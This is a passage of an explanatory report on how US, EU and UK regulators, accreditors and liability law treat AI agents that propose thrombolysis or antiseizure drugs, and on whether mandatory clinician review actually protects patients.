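In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance and imposes no duties. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a grid that would rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. An AI agent that entered its own thrombolysis orders would rate near the top on both scales. One that listed antiseizure drugs for a neurologist would rate lower on independence,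 though a wrong drug could still cause serious harm.

The FDA is also considering testing these products somewhat as medical boards test doctors. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a process in which a product would first be tested on benchmarks of knowledge, safety and communication, with extra ones for agents that carry out several steps. It would then have to perform well under realistic clinical conditions. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmarks and clinician review of sampled cases. These checks resemble the fixed case sets and random audits described earlier, but the paper does not specify how many cases would be enough.

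That exchange seems easier to defend for the antiseizure agent than for thrombolysis, because a clinic can often correct a poor choice of drug at the next visit, while a stroke center could not undo a fatal error it discovered months later.

The comment period closed on October 19, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments with competing views. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and did not issue the main guidance until years later, so rules for generative AI may also be years away.

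### Planned changes and reports of harm

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass, and the risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Congress put these plans into law in 2022, but the FDA's detailed guidance on writing them for AI is not binding.

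For the thrombolysis agent, a plan might allow the developer to replace the LLM checker if the new version blocks every planted severe error and does at least as well as the current one on 1,000 past cases. The developer could not use the plan to extend the agent from stroke to another disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use.

The developer may not control the underlying language model, which its supplier can change without renaming it. In the discussion paper, the FDA makes the device manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product and asks how contracts and technical controls could reveal a supplier's update. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information for the agency to consult. None of this would help a hospital whose antiseizure agent isn't a device. The hospital's contract would have to require notice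 of each update and enough time to replay old cases.

Federal regulations require a device manufacturer to report, within 30 days, any death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. The deadline is 5 working days if the manufacturer must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk to the public. A hospital has 10 working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer.

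Suppose the thrombolysis agent overlooks an anticoagulant, and the patient gets alteplase and dies of a brain hemorrhage. Both the hospital and the manufacturer have to report the death. If the neurologist notices the anticoagulant in time, the hospital has no federal duty to report, but the manufacturer must report the malfunction if it learns of it and a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Hospitals therefore need to tell manufacturers about errors that a gate or a clinician caught, because the manufacturers may never hear of them otherwise.

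If the antiseizure AI agent isn't a device, these reporting duties don't apply to it. A patient could have a severe reaction after the agent makes a bad proposal, and the only report might describe the drug without mentioning the agent.

### The 2022 letter on blocked brain arteries

The FDA authorizes a product for a particular use, but hospitals may come to use it differently. The clearest example in stroke care is triage software for large vessel occlusion, a blockage of one of the main arteries in the brain. The software checks a scan for signs of a blockage and alerts the stroke team so that someone reads the scan sooner. It does not diagnose a blockage or rule one out.

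In April 2022 the FDA sent clinicians a letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. Radiology Business reported that real-world use suggested some clinicians did not know the software was only for triage, and that the FDA warned misuse could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning* adds that a patient may have a blockage even when the software raises no alert. Some products don't examine every artery, so the absence of an alert might mean only that the software did not examine the blocked artery.

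Vivek Bansal, a physician, suggested in the same article that any over-reliance might come from teams trying to do the right thing under severe time pressure. The 2026 guidance now assumes that a clinician under such pressure can't properly review a recommendation.

The FDA then worked with manufacturers to explain the software's intended use, and continued its surveillance because the software may perform differently in practice than it did before release, according to *U.S. FDA Warns Not to Diagnose Using Stroke Triage Software* (2022). In July 2023 the FDA added a new study to its letter but left the recommendations unchanged. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues reminder on use of CADt devices* reports that the FDA funded the study, which again suggested that clinicians might not know what the software was for. The study may have covered practice from before the letter, so it doesn't prove that the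 letter failed.

A thrombolysis agent labeled as a second opinion could be misused in the same way if a busy team treats it as the first opinion, waiting for its answer before calling a stroke specialist. An auditor could detect this by checking the log times to see whether clinicians record their own decision before they open the agent's proposal.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is already binding, and it doesn't exempt software just because a clinician can review its recommendations. Software that informs treatment decisions belongs at least in class IIa, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. The thrombolysis agent probably belongs in class III. The antiseizure agent would also be a device, in class IIa or higher, even if the same product were exempt from the device rules in the United States. An independent certification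 body would have to assess both.

Manufacturers must already monitor their devices after sale. They have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient dies or deteriorates unexpectedly and seriously.

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need an independent assessment. These duties are law but do not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to August 2, 2028 for medical devices. They apply earlier, from December 2, 2027, to separate uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The table describes the main duties. A "provider" is the developer, and a "deployer" is the organization that uses the system, here the hospital.

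| Duty | What the AI Act requires | What it would mean for the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and reject its output or stop it | A neurologist can see both notes about the anticoagulant and reject a proposal as easily as accept it |
| Logging (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and provider and deployer keep the logs they control for at least six months | Six months covers the usual three-month stroke outcome, but may be too short to judge a seizure drug |
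| Deployer monitoring (Article 26) | The hospital assigns trained people with the authority to oversee the system, follows the instructions and watches for risks | If wrong valproate proposals increase, the hospital tells the provider and the authorities, and suspends use |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider collects and analyzes performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan | The developer compares error rates across hospitals and could notice a faulty update sooner than one clinic |

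Article 14 requires oversight suited to the risk, not a clinician's approval of every proposal. Sampled review of simple renewals might therefore be acceptable, while thrombolysis would need much closer control. The amendment did not postpone Article 72 of the Act, but that article applies only to high-risk systems, and the amendment did postpone the rules that classify devices as high-risk.

A product sold before August 2028 comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities are treated more strictly. An agent that a private hospital installs in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. It isn't clear how large an update to the underlying model would count as a significant change.

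Under a smaller duty that already applies, organizations that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) explains that the amendment removed any requirement to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. A hospital could meet this duty with a documented course, which may not make its neurologists better at catching the AI's wrong proposals.

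### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. Software that proposes treatment for a particular patient generally counts as a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, and needs a UKCA or CE mark. Both agents fit this description. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale, which in most cases require them to report serious incidents within 15 days. The regulator, the MHRA, has also set up a national commission on AI in healthcare, which only gives advice.

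NHS England's clinical safety standards place duties on hospitals as well as developers. A hospital must have a clinician responsible for the software's safety and must keep a record of its known hazards. For the antiseizure agent, those hazards might include an outdated medication list or a missing pregnancy status.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, published non-binding guidance on stroke software in 2024. NICE accepted three products, e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz, for helping to review CT brain scans while hospitals collect more evidence. Among other conditions, a health professional must also review the scans. NICE wanted more research before routine use of the other products it examined. The guidance covers image analysis, not agents that read a record and propose alteplase.

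The UK already has something close to a mandatory gate for the antiseizure drug valproate. Under safety measures introduced in January 2024, a woman under 55 may start it only if two specialists independently agree that no other treatment is effective or tolerated. An agent could collect the history the specialists need, but it could not replace either of them. A fixed rule could block a valproate proposal until the record contains both specialists' decisions.

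### What accreditors and medical societies ask

In the United States, the Joint Commission can make accreditation depend on safe practice. Its requirement to check two patient identifiers applies whether or not an agent is involved, so the identity gate has firmer backing than any other gate described here.

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They ask hospitals to assign responsibility for AI, test tools for risk and bias, monitor them after deployment, train staff, and report safety events confidentially. They also want closer monitoring for tools that have more influence on patient care, so the thrombolysis agent would be monitored more closely than software that drafts letters. The guidance doesn't specify an error rate at which a hospital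 should stop using an agent.

The American Heart Association, which also issues the US stroke guideline, published advice on evaluating and monitoring AI in November 2025. It similarly recommends checking riskier tools more thoroughly and continuing to check them all after deployment. It cites a survey in which only 61% of hospitals that used predictive AI had tested it on their own data. No neurological society seems to have published a standard for verification gates on treatment agents, so a stroke or epilepsy service has to set its own limits.

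### Who answers for a failed gate

No court seems to have decided a case about a failed verification gate, so lawyers have to reason from existing law. In the United States, a clinician is liable for care that falls below what a reasonable colleague would have given. A hospital can be liable for its employees' negligence and for choosing or maintaining equipment poorly. A developer can be liable for a defective product, though US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

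These rules can all apply to the same injury. The table gives the most likely starting point for some failures.

| What went wrong | Who would probably answer first | What the dispute would turn on |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's rules contained the wrong platelet limit | Developer | Whether the hospital had agreed to check the rules |
| The hospital connected the gate to a medication list without anticoagulants | Hospital | Whether the instructions specified the right data |
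| An update made the agent propose unsuitable seizure drugs | Developer | Whether the hospital knew of the update and could test it |
| A neurologist dismissed a correct warning | Clinician, and the hospital as employer | Whether she had time to read it, and how many false warnings came before |
| The gate wrongly blocked thrombolysis and nobody overrode it | Hospital or developer | Whether the clinician could see the reason and give the drug anyway |

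In 2008 the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims over the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review. Most AI devices take a less demanding route that generally doesn't protect against such claims.

In the EU, new liability rules cover products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They count software as a product and keep manufacturers liable for defects in updates they control. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. This should make it easier to sue the developer of an agent whose reasoning nobody outside the company can inspect. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

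Responsibility for a gradual decline is harder to assign because no single event reveals it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should ensure their products continue to work well, but in her experience "that's not always happening". The vendor can compare many hospitals, but only the hospital knows when its patients or record system have changed. A contract should therefore state who measures the error rate, how often, and who must switch the agent off.

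### Whether mandatory review protects patients

Supporters of mandatory review argue that a neurologist can get information the agent lacks by examining the patient and questioning the family. Review also gives one identifiable person the authority to stop a treatment, and legal responsibility gives that person a reason to check the agent's proposal carefully. If nobody had to approve the proposal, an injured patient might face a hospital and a developer that each blamed the other.

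Critics reply that the reviewer may get the blame without having had real control. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. The operator bears the legal and moral responsibility, while the technology and its maker stay protected. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people often can't do the checking these policies expect. The promise of oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable. Green would require institutions to show that oversight works before relying on it.

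The experiments on clinician review support parts of both arguments, since reviewers corrected serious errors in some and followed wrong advice in others. The FDA's position on urgent decisions also partly supports the critics, because the agency doubts that a clinician has time to check the basis of an urgent recommendation. But it responds by regulating the software as a device, and the clinician keeps the final decision.

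How the hospital organizes the review probably matters more than whether the law requires it. A neurologist who records her own decision before seeing the agent's proposal has a real chance of catching an error. If she has only 90 seconds to approve each proposal and one of them harms a patient, the log will contain her approval, even though the hospital set the time limit.

Article 26 of the AI Act will partly correct this by requiring hospitals to give overseers training, authority and support. It does not set a minimum time per case or require proof that overseers catch errors. A hospital could test this with the planted errors and hidden proposals described earlier. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the hospital will know about the problem, and it would be hard to justify blaming the neurologist alone for the next missed error.
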